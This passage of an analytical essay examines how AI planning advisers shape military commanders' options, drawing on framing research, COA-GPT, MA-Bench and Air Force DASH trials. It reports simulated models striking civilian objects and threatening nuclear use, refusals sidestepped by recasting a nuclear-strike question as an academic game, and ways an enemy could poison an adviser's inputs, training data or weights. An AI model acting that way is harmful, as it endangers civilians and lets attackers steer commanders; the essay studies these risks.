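*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models how much an official can gain by controlling what voters vote on. In the model, the official proposes a budget and voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback budget that the official does not control takes effect. The official, whom economists call the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows what the voters want. Each voter has an ideal budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it.

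Suppose, with invented numbers, that the deciding voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. If the fallback is $6 million, rejection leaves this voter $4 million short, so they will accept anything up to $14 million. If the fallback is $2 million, they will accept up to $18 million. As long as the fallback is below the voter's ideal, the highest proposal that can pass is twice the ideal minus the fallback. Once the fallback reaches the ideal, the official has nothing to gain.

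The voter wanted $10 million throughout and voted sensibly each time. The official gained because no one else could make a proposal. If a rival could have proposed $10 million, it would have won. Romer and Rosenthal point out that voters may be better off if the official can raise some tax without asking them. If voters must approve every dollar, the fallback is zero, and the official can use the strong threat of having no schools at all.

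Oregon's school budget votes provided a test. Before 1987, the fallback if voters rejected a district's budget was often zero or very low. For the next few years, a "safety net" guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

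The general with ten days to get the food in has a terrible fallback, since without a plan the ships can't dock. The general will therefore accept a costly plan if it is the only one that seems to work, and sending the staff back for others becomes less attractive each day. This can happen even if an AI adviser isn't exploiting the deadline, as long as it is the general's only source of plans and its scoring favours costly ones.

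Asking for more proposals may not help either. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who can keep making proposals and tailor each one to the outcome of earlier votes. The voters are sophisticated, and the setter cannot make binding promises about later proposals. The setter still gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, provided preferences meet a condition that holds in many realistic settings. The result is about group voting, so it fits a council of allied governments better than a single general, who can stop once a good plan is proposed.

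### Wording and decoys

Leaving out options works even on a perfectly rational commander. An adviser can also sway people by how it describes the options, but this relies on quirks of human psychology, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

In the best-known experiment, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme, whose outcome was certain. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance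 that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

The same paper describes an experiment that is less famous but perhaps closer to military planning. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices to make together:

- The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000.
- The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Most people (73%) chose both the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is better in every respect, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them picked the better one. An adviser that presents air strikes and mine clearance as separate decisions could lead a staff into a similar mistake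 without giving them any false figures.

Later experiments have generally found the disease effect, but a smaller one. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that when 36 research teams repeated the experiment, the effect was roughly 53% to 67% of its original size. When Gaines put a COVID version to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020, the gap between the two wordings was only about five percentage points, too small to rule out chance. But his wording had accidentally made it easier to see that the options were equivalent, and most other replications during the pandemic found the effect.

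Framing still affects people when they have an AI system to help them. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate* (Gurney, Miller and Pynadath, 2023), 400 people turned two dials to search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, first alone and then with an AI helper that controlled one of the dials. Some were told they were gaining points, and others that they were limiting a loss. The framing affected how people worked with the helper, and some people, particularly in the loss group, trusted it too much and did worse. The experimenters supplied the frame, so the study does not measure what happens when the AI system supplies it.

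A review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concludes that framing is powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves. But some frames are easier to undo than others. Turning "400 will die" into "200 will live" only requires subtracting from the total, while to turn "reopen the port" into "get the food in", the general has to know or ask what the port was for.

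A decoy is an option that makes another look better. Suppose people are torn between two products, and a shop adds a third that is clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. In many experiments, more people then choose the product that is clearly better than the third. Plan C in the rocket example is this kind of decoy. B is as restrained as C and more effective, while A is more effective than C but less restrained. Including C may therefore make B more attractive.

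Decoys may not matter much outside the laboratory. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, acknowledge dozens of demonstrations but argue that the effect may be confined to stylised choices. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) add that researchers had shown it only where people were almost indifferent between the main options, which is where it does the least harm. In an experiment on risky choices, Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found a smaller effect than earlier work had suggested, and it varied considerably between people. The commander in the example already preferred B to A by half a point and needed no decoy, so including C mattered far less than leaving out E.

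### Human staffs do this too

A sceptic could reply that commanders and presidents have always depended on lists drawn up by others. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser and later secretary of state, described this in a memoir extract in Time's *Special Section*. He wrote that a typical government department, if forced to offer a choice, will present "two absurd alternatives as straw men bracketing its preferred option". He added that a completely ignorant decision-maker could keep the departments happy by always choosing the middle option.

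According to The Harvard Crimson, Nixon most dreaded a single recommendation that the agencies had already negotiated among themselves, which he could only accept or reject. To avoid this, his White House collected recommendations from each agency. But Kissinger, who had himself complained about filtered options, screened them with his staff before they reached the president.

The sceptic is right that human staffs filtered options long before AI advisers did, and a fair comparison is with those staffs as they actually work. AI advisers still differ from them in several ways that affect how easily a commander can notice the filtering.

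When human advisers are rivals, such as an air force and a navy that want different plans, each has a reason to point out what the other left out. These disagreements don't always reach the decision-maker, as Nixon's complaint about negotiated recommendations shows, but when they do, they can reveal missing options. If both services draft their proposals with the same AI adviser, they may omit the same options. Separate AI advisers could in principle compete too, but only if they differ in ways that matter for the decision.

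Human interests are also easier to guess. A president who knows that the navy likes ships can discount its advice, and Kissinger's trick of looking for the middle option works only because departments are predictable. The commander in the rocket example did not know that the adviser weighted military effect at 0.8. The software has no career or budget to protect, which is an advantage, but that doesn't guarantee good weights. Romer and Rosenthal note that a school superintendent who pushes for a large budget may sincerely believe in it, but voters pay the same amount either way.

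When an AI adviser produces plans in minutes, a rejected idea has less chance to come up again in informal conversation. But the adviser can also produce a second set with little extra time or effort, whereas a tired human staff has good reason to defend its first. If the commander uses some of the time saved to get another set with a different starting point, the AI adviser has the advantage over the human staff.

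Uniformity seems to be the AI adviser's biggest disadvantage compared with human staffs. Suppose three headquarters review the same operation, and each staff independently has a 30% chance of missing the fishing harbour. All three will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If all three instead rely entirely on one AI adviser that has the same 30% chance of missing it and gives them all the same answer, they will all miss it 30% of the time. Real staffs are less independent than this, because their officers attended similar schools and follow the same doctrine. But no chief of staff has ever drafted options for as many people as now use Maven. Uniformity does make faults faster to correct. Once somebody finds one in shared software, its developers can fix it everywhere, while retraining thousands of officers takes years.

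An AI adviser is probably easier to question than a human one, except about why an option is missing. A junior officer can ask it the same awkward question ten times without annoying it or risking a bad report. A commander can tell it to argue against its own recommendation, which a colonel who had spent two days on the plan might resent. But a human planner who discarded an option may remember doing so and can explain why, honestly or not. A language model will usually produce a plausible reason, but that reason may have had nothing to do with the omission.

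Asking for a new ranking is safer than asking for an explanation. If the commander in the rocket example had told the adviser to score every plan it had considered, weighting military effect and restraint equally, plan E would have ranked first within seconds. But the commander had just turned down the software's top-ranked plan, and may have seen no reason to ask.

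## Where an AI adviser's framing comes from

The adviser in the rocket example gave military effect four times as much weight as restraint, a ratio that nobody in the headquarters had chosen. Real systems contain many such choices, most of them made before the commander sees the first slide. Programmers make some deliberately. Others come from a language model's training text and may go unnoticed until someone tests the model.

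### One plan, from data to slide

COA-GPT, the prototype from the US Army's research laboratory, is a useful example because its developers published the instructions they gave it. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) connected OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The model had to plan how an armoured force would cross a river with four bridges, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side.

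COA-GPT built its picture of the situation from a one-sentence mission, a short description of the river and bridges, and a list of each unit's type, position and side. Some versions also received a satellite image with the forces marked on it. There were no intelligence reports, so the model never had to choose between conflicting accounts. A system in a real headquarters has to make that choice, and whatever it discards can't appear in any later plan.

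Every unit on the list was either friendly or hostile, which left no place for civilians or neutral forces. The prompt also included brief excerpts from doctrine that named six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. These categories are sensible for a river crossing, but any plan built from them is a plan to fight. Software limited to units and bridges could not have represented the fishing harbour in the port example, let alone recommended it.

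To generate a plan, the model commanded each friendly unit either to move to a point, fighting any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. Under US doctrine, a course of action should be complete, and the prompt defined a complete plan as one in which every friendly unit had a command. Users could type corrections in ordinary language, but the model still had to translate them into the same two commands. To keep a unit in reserve, a user would have had to send it to a quiet spot on the map.

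A points system then served as a proxy for success. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and each unit that retreated over a bridge. The published list of rewards has no separate entry for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

This scoring can give different battles the same total. In one hypothetical battle, ten units cross, destroy twelve enemy units and lose eight of their own, for a score of 100 + 120 − 80 = 140. In another, ten units cross, destroy four enemy units and lose none, for 100 + 40 = 140. Most commanders would strongly prefer one of these results to the other, but a table of total scores would show a tie.

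COA-GPT could offer several plans for a user to choose from. A companion paper, *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), describes how officers might use a mature version. In one fictional scene, a major under rocket attack receives three alternatives "prioritized by expected success rate". The first two have much higher rates, so the major concentrates on those. The ranking has more or less removed the third plan from consideration, although the major can still see it. McDowell and colleagues also want future tools to cover moral, political and civilian consequences and to let staff change the selection criteria, which would give the major other ways to sort the list.

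The last stage is the wording. COA-GPT's developers told the model to write an overview of each plan explaining why it was feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. Military doctrine treats these criteria as tests that a plan may fail, but the model was told to argue that each plan met them. It wrote that argument before the plan was simulated, since COA-GPT ran simulations only after the user had approved a final version. Human staffs also argue for their plans, but an officer who can't think of a reason why a plan is feasible may hesitate.

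### What COA-GPT's score left out

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of COA-GPT and simulated each plan ten times. Even without human corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI methods. After corrections, the best version came within 3.4% of the total score of a human expert who had played the scenario 15 times. Despite the close scores, the expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy ones, while COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods. The developers suggest this was because COA-GPT's units kept their opening commands throughout, whereas the expert could react.

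The enemy was also easy to plan against, because its ground forces moved to fixed positions and fired at whatever came within range, and its aircraft flew a set patrol. The human feedback consisted of two standard instructions, one of which told both friendly aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation. So the experiment shows that a language model can turn a correction into a higher-scoring plan, but it has little bearing on how a commander would choose between plans or notice that one was missing.

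In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, likens COA-GPT's casualty counts to the body count that the Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. Gallitelli points out that the metrics omit the will of the enemy and of the population, harm to civilians, and the long-term consequences of a battle. They also don't account for what Clausewitz called friction, the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. Gallitelli still sees a crucial advantage in software that can produce dozens of plans.

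Some of this criticism would apply to any experiment. Researchers need a simple score to compare five methods, and nobody used this one to make decisions in a real battle. The danger is that software used in a headquarters will keep a score chosen for convenience in the laboratory, and its users will see the ranking but not the reasons for it.

### What has followed

COA-GPT is an early system, and its language model is long out of date. Newer designs divide the work among several AI agents and test the plans against a simulated opponent. The *IFPV* framework (May 2026) achieved 19.4% more mission success than a single-step language model and cut the average cost of operations by 41.7%. A better simulated opponent fixes one of COA-GPT's weaknesses, but success and cost still measure only how well a plan carries out the mission, not whether the mission was the right one.

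COA-GPT was given its mission. More recent models can draft the mission analysis themselves, which is the step where the problem gets defined as "reopen the port". *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., October 2026) tested twenty models on this step, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each of ten invented crises, every model read a packet of ten to twelve documents and wrote a brief. A separate AI model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that military planners had written.

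The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of models, briefs included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer. About 60% of the failures were omissions, fewer than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements, and 28% were unclassified. In one case, a table in the packet named seven partner governments. Claude Opus 5 cited the table three times in its brief but referred to the governments only as "willing regional partners". The phrase is accurate, but a commander who read only the brief would have no reason to ask which governments it meant.

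The models also presented doubtful information as fact. The planners had listed specific mistakes for the grader to look for, such as treating an unconfirmed report as established. In the part of the brief that sets out the known facts, models made 44% of the listed mistakes they could have made.

*MA-Bench* has no human baseline, so it can't show that the models do worse than a human staff. A 3,000-word limit also forced some of the omissions, since GPT-6 Astra scored higher without it. But commanders need short briefs, and somebody has to decide what to leave out. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, the lead company in Thunderforge. They therefore have a commercial interest in the subject, although the results are unfavorable to the product.

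### What models tend to recommend

When a prompt leaves a choice open, the model chooses according to its own habits. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (March 2026) measured some of these habits in seven models: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5 accessed directly. They gave the models seven common business dilemmas, each with two possible answers, and averaged each model's answers over 50 runs.

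The models' answers were similar on most of the dilemmas. They overwhelmingly favoured making a distinctive product over competing on cost, using technology to assist workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short. The answers differed between models only on whether to explore new markets or exploit existing ones. Romasanta and colleagues call this fashionable advice "trendslop" and point out that Walmart and Costco built huge businesses on low costs.

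A general preference for the long term isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers treat an even split as neutral, but a good consultant who knew nothing about a company might also lean one way. It is more serious that details about the company made so little difference. In over 15,000 trials with ChatGPT, the researchers varied the industry and the amount of background, from a bare label to a detailed description. On average, this changed the share of trendy answers by just 11%, and it didn't always reduce it.

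Better prompts did not reliably help either. Another 15,000 trials varied the instructions, for example by demanding a list of pros and cons or promising a reward. For the questions about distinctive products and assisting workers, no change reduced the trendy answers by even 2%. Answers to the other five dilemmas shifted by 22% on average, but largely because of the order of the options. Reversing that order made the favoured answer 19% less likely.

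When ChatGPT didn't have to choose one option, it often recommended doing both. The researchers call this the "hybrid trap", because low-cost and premium strategies require different kinds of organisation. In a military headquarters, the same habit might lead to a plan to attack the headland and clear the channel at once, with too few troops for either.

The usual explanation is that models learn from text in which some ideas appear far more often and more favourably than others. *Mean Articulation Machines*, a conceptual paper on AI and business strategy, argues that models mostly reproduce frequent patterns and rarely produce unusual ones, though later training on human ratings also changes their behaviour. This explanation fits the results, but Romasanta and colleagues did not test it by training a model on different text, and they did not test military questions. Some ideas are fashionable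 in armed forces too, and a model trained on thousands of articles in praise of speed might well recommend it, though this is speculation. Whether such leanings make the plans people consider more alike depends on what users do with the advice.

### Escalation and harm to civilians

Most military tests make the model the decision-maker rather than an adviser, so they are only indirect evidence about advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, from October 2025, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models sometimes ordered strikes on civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The models also accepted more harm as a crisis went on, with the study's average estimate of non-combatant casualties rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the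 late ones.

The study used off-the-shelf models that are now old, and it had no human players for comparison, so its absolute numbers are weak evidence about systems in use today. The gap between Llama and Gemini is more useful, because both models faced the same kinds of crisis. A headquarters that swapped one model for another, as NATO's version of Maven allows, could therefore change the kind of advice it receives.

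In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), GPT-5.2 and other models made the decisions in simulated nuclear crises. All of them made nuclear threats, but they used tactical nuclear weapons less readily, and full strategic war was rare. In two of GPT-5.2's games, it happened only because the simulation randomly escalated the model's choice. None of the models made even a symbolic concession when it was losing, and when they de-escalated, they only became less aggressive.

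The paper suggests two reasons. Training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or the models may reason that any concession would ruin their reputation. If an AI adviser had the same tendency, its list of options could look varied, running from mild to severe pressure, but include no proposal for a settlement. Nobody has shown that this happens with advice. A staff could easily check by asking for plans in a war that is going badly and counting how many involve giving something up.

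### How the wording of a question changes the advice

People choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives saved rather than lives lost, and language models can too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in October with 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. Each question had two versions, one giving a course of action's chance of success (for example, 60%) and the other its chance of not succeeding (40%). The models answered yes, no or uncertain.

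The answer changed in 32.4% of cases. Outright reversals between yes and no were very rare, at 0.63%. Most often the model was uncertain when it read about success and said no when it read about failure. The rates for the seven models were:

| Model | Cases in which the wording changed the answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
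| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Random variation explains only a small part of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeating a question in identical words changed the answer about 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the wording switched between success and failure. Stating both probabilities in the question lowered the 34% rate to 6.7%, while telling the model to look past the wording lowered it only to 22.8%.

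In an earlier study, *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models in February and found that conversational models were sensitive to wording, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were not. They suspect that training in mathematics explains the difference. Their finding is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are both reasoning models. The results may conflict because Ge and colleagues used gambles with payoffs that a model can calculate, whereas questions about careers or surgery leave open how much each outcome is worth. If so, reasoning models' military advice would also be sensitive to wording, because no formula gives the value of an objective such as a port.

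Some models are less swayed by framing when they have background information, but others are not. Chandramouli and Gernand tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Llama 4 Maverick, all without a reasoning step, in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (November 2026). With only the basic scenario, the models chose the safe option between 27 and 79 percentage points less often when it was described as a loss rather than a gain. The researchers then let each model read up to four short cards about the options. GPT-4.1's gap shrank from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's grew from 60 to 66. Most of the cards happened to count against the risky option, so even the improvements may be partly due to what the cards said.

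Wording can change the probabilities an AI adviser gives even when its choice stays almost the same. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, autumn 2026) tested Jev, a model built to return choices and probabilities to other software, on a classic framing problem. Jev took the certain option every time under one wording and 97% of the time under the other, but the probability it gave the risky option was about 34 percentage points higher under the second wording. That shift would barely affect a program that used only Jev's choice, but a program that dropped every option below some probability could produce a different list.

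In all these experiments, the person asking supplied the wording. An AI adviser can therefore repeat a headquarters' own phrasing back to it as a recommendation. If a staff described the port operation in terms of the ships it might lose and then received cautious advice, it could mistake that advice for independent confirmation.

### What suppliers decide

The causes described so far don't require anyone to want to steer a commander, but companies do deliberately decide what their systems will discuss. In the *MA-Bench* tests, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs mid-sentence without explanation. It stopped every brief on one crisis and four of five on another. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike. All nine models took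 part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game.

Such limits are presumably meant to prevent harm, and a refusal is easy to see. A brief that breaks off without explanation is worse, because a hurried officer might take it for the whole analysis. Suppliers also shape advice by adapting a model to a customer. By November 2024, Scale AI had adapted Meta's Llama 3 for military work, including generating courses of action. Whoever picks the examples for that kind of training influences what the model treats as a normal plan.

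Yilma Makonnen argues in *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, July 2026) that states now delegate part of their perception to private firms. The main example is Palantir, whose software in Ukraine has reportedly combined satellite images, drone video, radar and ground reports into one picture. The firm influences which information enters the picture and which threats stand out. Outsiders may be unable to inspect how it does so, and an army that depends on the platform finds it hard to impose limits or switch to another.

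Makonnen does not accuse Palantir of slanting the picture and accepts that such systems may improve precision and even leave better records. He argues about who has influence but does not measure how that influence changes decisions. A company that sold both drones and planning software would have a motive to favour plans that use a lot of drones, though this is a possibility rather than a documented case. It would also be hard to prove that the motive had shaped the software, because engineers who sincerely believe in drones might build the same product.

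### Enemies, and one's own side

The best-documented way to corrupt a military metric is to report false numbers. Gallitelli recounts that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy deaths and played down their own losses to please their superiors. A later survey found that only 2% of American commanders had considered the body count an effective measure. The units only had to know which number their superiors wanted, and needed no access to the Pentagon's computers. Similarly, an officer who knows what an AI adviser rewards can skew its advice through false reports, without access to the system itself.

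An enemy can exploit the same knowledge from outside. Armies have used dummy tanks and false radio traffic for generations, and a system with fixed priorities could make such tricks more effective. If the enemy in the port example learned that the adviser ranks threats by the number of guns, it could place dummy guns on the headland to make the air strikes in Plan B look more urgent and draw aircraft from elsewhere. The general's staff would have reasoned correctly, and each gun would appear in the imagery. COA-GPT's evaluation could not have exposed this weakness, because the enemy in it never tried to deceive anyone.

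Tampering goes further, because the attacker directly changes a document the adviser reads, the data developers train it on, or the model itself. The simplest form needs no technical skill, since a planted rumour could mislead an adviser that treats unconfirmed reports as facts, as the models in *MA-Bench* often did. No well-established public case shows an enemy gaining control of a commander's options in this way, but that is weak reassurance because a successful attacker would keep quiet and an embarrassed victim might too.

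In the rocket example, a very small change to the weights could push Plan E off the list. The commander would see the same list whether an enemy, a salesman or a programmer making a rough guess had set the weights. The cause starts to matter once somebody finds the fault, because correcting a bad guess solves the problem, but an enemy who loses one way of hiding Plan E will look for another.

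## Whether AI advice widens or narrows the options considered

Although an adviser with bad weights can remove Plan E from the list, a staff without an adviser may never think of it. Software that drafts hundreds of plans in an hour could find some that a staff with time for only two or three would miss. The US Air Force has been testing such software, with impressive results.

### The case for widening

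In the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software developers work alongside military crews in Las Vegas to build prototype tools for one part of managing a battle. In DASH-2, held in 2025, the task was to choose which available weapon system should destroy an identified target. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, then built their tools in two weeks. The organisers compared the speed, quantity and quality of the crews' work with and without the software.

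Henley, of the Air Force's own public affairs staff, reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that AI software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The software was about as accurate as the people.

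Later the same year, DASH-3 set American, Canadian and British operators and AI tools from seven teams the harder task of producing whole courses of action. The problems ranged from standard ones, such as planning an airstrike or finding somewhere to land aircraft whose base had been damaged, to more obscure ones, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and valid.

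Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gives a reason to expect software to find more varied options as well as find them faster. A bomber may be able to approach a target from several directions, each with its own risks and need for refuelling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defences. Software can work through many of these combinations and keep several available as the situation changes, while a crew with only an hour will probably settle on one or two.

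Evidence from business supports the same conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of ten business plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a European startup accelerator. Investors were at least as interested in the AI-written plans as in the originals, although GPT-3.5 was a weak model even by the standards of 2024. The researchers also described to GPT-4 how a business school might spend a billion-dollar gift and asked it to attack the plan, and it raised 15 objections. They point out that software, unlike a junior employee, doesn't feel awkward about contradicting the boss.

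### What the Air Force's numbers count

Ohlund described most of the caveats about DASH-3 himself in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training, allowed them an hour and kept them under stress. Most of the operators knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Because real performance data are classified, everyone worked with unclassified approximations. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people often forgot parts of it under pressure.

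The company behind the 97% figure had also reworked every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing so that its tool could process them. The comparison is between the best of several tools and the operators as a whole. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or an average tool and an average crew. None of the tools was ready for operational use. Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the programme's model for producing an executable plan.

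DASH-2 had a different weakness, which was the quality of the AI tools' plans. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the programme's team, told reporters that people had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the AI tools ten in about eight seconds, but that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. Claude blamed the two-week schedule. DASH-3 doesn't show whether the tools improved in this respect, because its simulation could not fully include weather and staff had to add airfield closures and delays by hand.

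The published numbers for DASH-2 are also hard to reconcile. Ten plans is about three times as many as three, not 30 times, and 300 solutions per problem is far more than ten. The larger figures may count output per hour, or pairings of a weapon with a target, rather than complete plans. If they count pairings, the same missile fired from two aircraft would count as two options.

Practice could account for some of the human improvement in these tests, since people usually do better on a second attempt. Executive Gov describes a DASH experiment in which battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools, then a similar one with the new software.

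The speed is still useful when, for example, a crew has minutes to save a drifting ship and a tool can produce a workable plan in seconds. But a commander cannot read 300 plans, and if the briefing still has room for only three, someone or something has to discard the other 297. Software that writes 300 plans shows the commander the 1% it ranks highest, whereas a staff that writes only three can show all of them. The software's three may well be better than the staff's, but the commander now depends more on how options are filtered, even though the software generated far more of them.

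The 2026 experiments continued in the same direction. After a larger test in May, known as MASH, Ohlund said the early results showed the potential to "substantially expand the volume of viable options available to commanders". *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported in July that the analysis was still under way. The next DASH put a member of the Space Force in charge of a joint crew. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports the organisers' conclusion, based partly on workload data, that good software can free up operators' attention in both services. Volume and workload are useful measures, but neither shows how much the plans differ.

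### Number, variety and fit

People who say that AI widens a commander's options may mean that it increases the number of options, their variety (how much they differ from one another), or their fit (how well they address the real problem, which may differ from the problem as written).

Suppose the AI adviser in the port example offers twelve plans instead of three. Ten are air attacks on the headland at different hours and with different aircraft, one is a landing and one is a night convoy. The general still has only three kinds of plan, and all of them end at the same port. Adding a plan to bribe the gun crews would increase the variety but would not help much while mines still block the channel. A list with only the fishing harbour on it would have no variety, but that option might be the best fit.

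The variety of options is harder to measure than their number, because somebody has to decide when two plans are really different. Fit is even harder to measure. The judges in DASH-3 could check whether a plan for protecting the ship would work, and their verdict is good evidence that the plan fit the task as set. But the organisers had fixed that task in advance, as in many experiments on automation bias, so the verdict can't show whether the commander should instead have evacuated the crew and let the ship sink.

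### When AI helps define the problem

One trial did vary whether people had AI while they were working out what the problem was. Kim, Lin and Wu (2024), in *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*, registered its design before it began. MBA students at an elite business school read a short case about a company with falling profits. They explained the causes, listed the company's strategic options and picked the best one. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

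- The first had no AI.
- The second diagnosed the problem unaided and used a language model only to develop options.
- The third used the language model for both the diagnosis and the options.

The researchers planned to count the options and have two coders, who did not know which group an answer came from, sort them into strategic and operational ones. Roughly, a strategic option changes what business the company is in or how it competes, such as leaving a market, while an operational option makes the existing business run better, such as negotiating cheaper supplies. The coders would also judge whether the options were mutually exclusive, since a list of things the company could do all at once doesn't offer much of a choice.

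*More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a study of 305 students, found that AI increased the number of options. It also found less strategic focus among students who had AI from the start, but not among those who had it only for the later stages. The proposed explanation is that the AI's account of the problem created "cognitive anchors that bind subsequent search".

An invented case shows how this could happen. A student asks a chatbot why a furniture company's profits are falling, and it lists rising timber prices, late deliveries, high staff turnover and weak online advertising. Each cause suggests remedies, so the student soon has a dozen options, such as new suppliers, a better warehouse system and higher wages. All are sensible, but all are based on the assumption that the company will keep making the same furniture for the same customers. A student who starts without the chatbot may write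 only that people no longer buy expensive furniture. That diagnosis is cruder, but it raises the question of whether to stay in the business. If this student then asks the chatbot for options, it will be working on a strategic problem.

The explanation fits the difference between the two AI groups well. Both groups had an AI that could produce options with little effort, so a general tendency of language models to suggest operational fixes should have affected both. But the researchers worked backward from their results to the explanation, and they present it as a proposal. Options can also lose strategic focus and still fit the company's problem. If the real trouble is a badly run warehouse, students who list practical repairs have understood it better than those who want to leave the furniture business.

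The trial suggests that when a military staff brings AI into the planning process matters. A staff that writes its own restated mission before asking an AI adviser for courses of action resembles the second group, while one that has the adviser summarise the order and draft the mission resembles the third. Both may end up with more plans than an unaided staff, so counting plans would not distinguish between them.

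People can also find more options without AI. In the experiments reported in *Discovering Alternative Strategies*, strategic frameworks (the checklists and diagrams taught in business schools) broadened the alternatives people considered.

### Broader analysis without clearly better forecasts

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, a paper in the journal *Strategy Science*, found no clear sign that a broader view of a problem helped people judge it. In its experiment, 348 people who had held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy watched videos from two startups that had sought money on Kickstarter. One offered a water-filter bottle, met its funding goal and went on to succeed. The other offered a device for charging and storing things at a power socket, and failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each startup and predicted which would do better.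 Some had a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per startup.

The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to the customer. They defined breadth as the number of categories each person used across the two startups, and depth as the average number of points in each category.

| Group | Breadth | Depth | Picked the successful startup |
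|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, no AI | 4.10 | 2.39 | 62% |
| No time limit, AI | 9.42 | 1.59 | 66% |
| Time limit, no AI | 3.23 | 2.43 | 54% |
| Time limit, AI | 4.15 | 1.48 | 65% |

AI more than doubled breadth for people with unlimited time. For people in a hurry, it raised breadth to about the level of unhurried people without AI. But in both groups, chatbot users said less about each category, and the differences in prediction were too small to rule out chance.

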